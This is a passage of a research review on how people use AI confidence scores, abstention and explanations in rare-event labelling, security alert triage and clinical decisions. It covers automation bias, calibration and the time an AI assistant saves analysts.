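*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) first reanalyses an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous "blast" cells and others. When 10% of the cells were blasts, the average student missed 51.1% of them, although the students knew the proportion. Taking the majority view of seven students raised the miss rate. A majority vote improves on individuals only if the average voter is right more than half the time. For example, if three people each have a 48.9% chance of recognising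 a blast and err independently, their majority recognises it 48.4% of the time. Giving each alert to several analysts may therefore fail for the rarest attacks.

The researchers then ran a field experiment with 290 people on DiagnosUs, a platform where users compete for small prizes by labelling medical images. Participants got no feedback on two-thirds of the images, and the share of blasts among these was always 20%. They saw the right answer after each response for the other third, where the share of blasts was either 20% or 50%. Some participants answered yes or no, while others used a slider to give the probability of a blast.

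When blasts made up 50% of the feedback, people missed fewer of them on the images without feedback but raised more false alarms. When blasts made up 20%, individuals missed about 35–40% of them, whether they answered yes or no or gave a probability. Combining nine people's answers for each image gave a miss rate of 28% with yes/no answers and a far lower rate with probabilities. Averaging probabilities takes into account how confident each person is, which a yes/no vote does not. If five people say 45% and four say 90%, most would vote "no", but the average is 65%.

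The researchers also recalibrated the probabilities with the same formula as Platt scaling, fitted to the images with known answers. Correcting each person's answers separately raised individual misses to about 60%, probably because a calibrated probability for a doubtful cell is often below 50% when blasts are rare, and the researchers counted anything below 50% as a "no". The averages of these corrected answers were much too low, since about 75% of the images with an average between 29% and 43% were blasts. A second correction, fitted to the averages, cut misses to about 9%, and false alarms were about 3%.

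The benefits extended to image classifiers that the researchers trained on the labels. Among those using labels from the 20% feedback groups, the classifier trained on the fully corrected labels missed the fewest blasts. The participants were contest players rather than security analysts, and two of the researchers work for Centaur Labs, the company behind DiagnosUs. But a security team could try the same approach by mixing solved attacks into the queue, telling analysts how they did, and asking for probabilities instead of verdicts. In the queue with 1,450 escalations a day, 50 practice cases would use up the remaining capacity.

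### What analysts do with a confidence score

Showing analysts the AI's confidence might help them decide which verdicts to question. Chowdhury and Tanvir's simulation, described earlier, modeled such displays, but with conventional classifiers and simulated analysts. Each of its three thresholds represented an analyst's reaction to a display: 50% with no confidence shown, 70% with raw confidence, and 9.1% with corrected confidence and a recommendation based on costs.

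The simpler classifier missed far more attacks with raw confidence on display than with none. Chowdhury and Tanvir say that their second classifier, a random forest, shows the same pattern, but its missed attacks rose only from 27,400 to 27,509. Its false alarms fell from 12,034 to 7,681, so the total penalty for errors was slightly lower with raw confidence on display. With corrected confidence, the random forest missed only 77 attacks. The simulation shows what would happen if people behaved in these ways, but gives no evidence that they do. Chowdhury and Tanvir designed a study with 40 participants to test this, but had not yet run it.

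Rajhans (2026), in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, did test people. Twelve security analysts and twelve students each triaged 16 simulated alerts, four with each of these displays:

| Display beside the AI's recommendation | Correct decisions | Time per alert |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence alone | 65% | 18.4 seconds |
| Short written reason | 71% | 16.7 seconds |
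| What would have changed the recommendation | 78% | 21.2 seconds |
| Confidence, with a written reason on request | 82% | 19.1 seconds |

Confidence alone gave the worst results, and 42% of participants said they glanced at it but rarely looked into the details. Nobody worked without AI, so the study can't show whether any display was better than none. The study is also small, with 96 decisions per display. Rajhans works for Palo Alto Networks, a security company.

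The display with the best accuracy took about 4% longer per alert than the one showing only confidence. Even that small delay could matter to a team working near capacity. A team that handles 1,500 cases a day with the faster display would handle about 1,445 with the slower one, so it would fall behind if 1,450 cases were escalated each day.

Clinical trials have tested what happens when the scores are wrong. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, asked 259 clinicians to treat patients with breathing failure, described in written cases. The AI gave each patient a score from 0 to 100 for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. After three cases without AI, half the clinicians saw all the scores. For the others, the message "the model defers to you" replaced every wrong score and a few right ones.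 These are the results for the conditions where the AI was wrong or the system withheld its score:

| Outcome | No AI | Scores shown | Scores withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Patients who needed a treatment and didn't get it | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Patients who got a treatment they didn't need | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Wrong scores clearly made decisions worse. Withholding them prevented the extra unnecessary treatments but not the extra omissions. Clinicians may have taken a withheld score as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition, even though they had to confirm beforehand that it wasn't one. If analysts react the same way, abstention will send them the hardest alerts and wrongly suggest that these are harmless. Simulations of abstention usually assume that people decide such cases as well as they would without AI, and learning to defer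 depends on an estimate of how well people decide them.

The cases without AI always came first, so fatigue or practice may explain part of the difference from that baseline. Experience with AI may also help. When the AI abstained, clinicians who had used such tools before omitted needed treatments 2 percentage points more often than they did without AI, compared with 13 points for the rest. But the experienced group also included more physicians and older clinicians, and the study was too small to test this difference.

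In other studies, showing people uncertainty had a clearer effect on their trust than on the quality of their decisions. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine physicians reviewed outlines that an AI had drawn on spinal scans. When they could see where the AI was uncertain, their average trust in it rose from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5, and the time per scan fell from 45 to 39 seconds. The reported results don't include the accuracy of their judgments, and higher trust is an improvement only if the outlines deserved it. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) cites research in which showing confidence helped people judge when to trust a model but was not enough to improve joint decisions. It also cites a study in which overstating the model's confidence made people more accurate, presumably because they had been ignoring good advice.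 A calibrated score may therefore not lead to the best human decisions.

People might learn to correct a badly scaled score. *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) tested this in an online experiment, and Jabbour and colleagues cite it as evidence that people can. But an ideal observer could use the experiment's scores to tell right AI decisions from wrong ones 97% of the time. GPT-4o's confidence on medical exam questions would have been higher for a right answer than for a wrong one only about 60% of the time. To learn, people also need to find out when the AI was wrong, and they never do for closed alerts.

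### Over-reliance and benefit

Over-reliance, or automation bias, means accepting an automated recommendation despite evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms next to suggestions they believed came from an AI. The least experienced were right 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Even the most experienced fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong, so the figures may not match those for a real product. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians were right 62.5% of the time with correct AI advice and 40.0% with incorrect advice, and their own confidence did not track whether the AI was right.

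People also ignore good advice. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered 37.0% of difficult questions correctly alone and 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer. They knew the AI had been right about 76% of the time, so they would probably have done much better by copying its answers. Adding explanations didn't help. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), the AI's confidence poorly predicted whether people switched to its answer, while explanations that pointed to specific evidence in the question increased appropriate switching by 12%. As in Rajhans's study, people made better use of reasons they could check than of a number alone.

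Results from medical trials are mixed. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a randomised study in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnoses, and a later one that found modest gains. Both studies used a model that is now old. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026) found that 16 clinicians became significantly more confident with AI help but not significantly more accurate. A 2026 systematic review, *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine*, rated the evidence for better diagnosis as low-certainty.

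Over-reliance is not inevitable, though. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which a chatbot interviewed patients before they saw a specialist. A classifier did little better than guessing at telling from the physicians' notes whether they had received the chatbot's assessment. The physicians evidently did not copy the assessments wholesale, but the result also suggests that the chatbot hardly improved their decisions.

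The clearest benefit in security triage so far is speed. Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou, in *Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps*, worked as entry-level analysts in a university SOC and built an assistant that gathers evidence and drafts a report. They handled eight real tickets both with and without the assistant, which took 68 minutes in total with it and 105 without. Part of the saving on any one ticket came from having seen it before. On tickets they were seeing for the first time, they averaged about 10 minutes with the assistant and 16 without it, but these were different tickets, four in each group, and the researchers were testing their own tool. In a follow-up, *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), experienced analysts had access to the assistant for four months and kept the final decision.

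In a busy queue, a saving of that size would reduce delays disproportionately. If every case took 36% less time, a team with a capacity of 1,500 cases a day could handle about 2,330. With 1,450 escalations a day, the average time in the system would drop from 29 minutes to less than two. The team could then lower its threshold and review more of the alerts that the system now closes. But if analysts saved the time by accepting verdicts they used to check, the delay would fall just as much, and the extra missed attacks would be recorded as benign.
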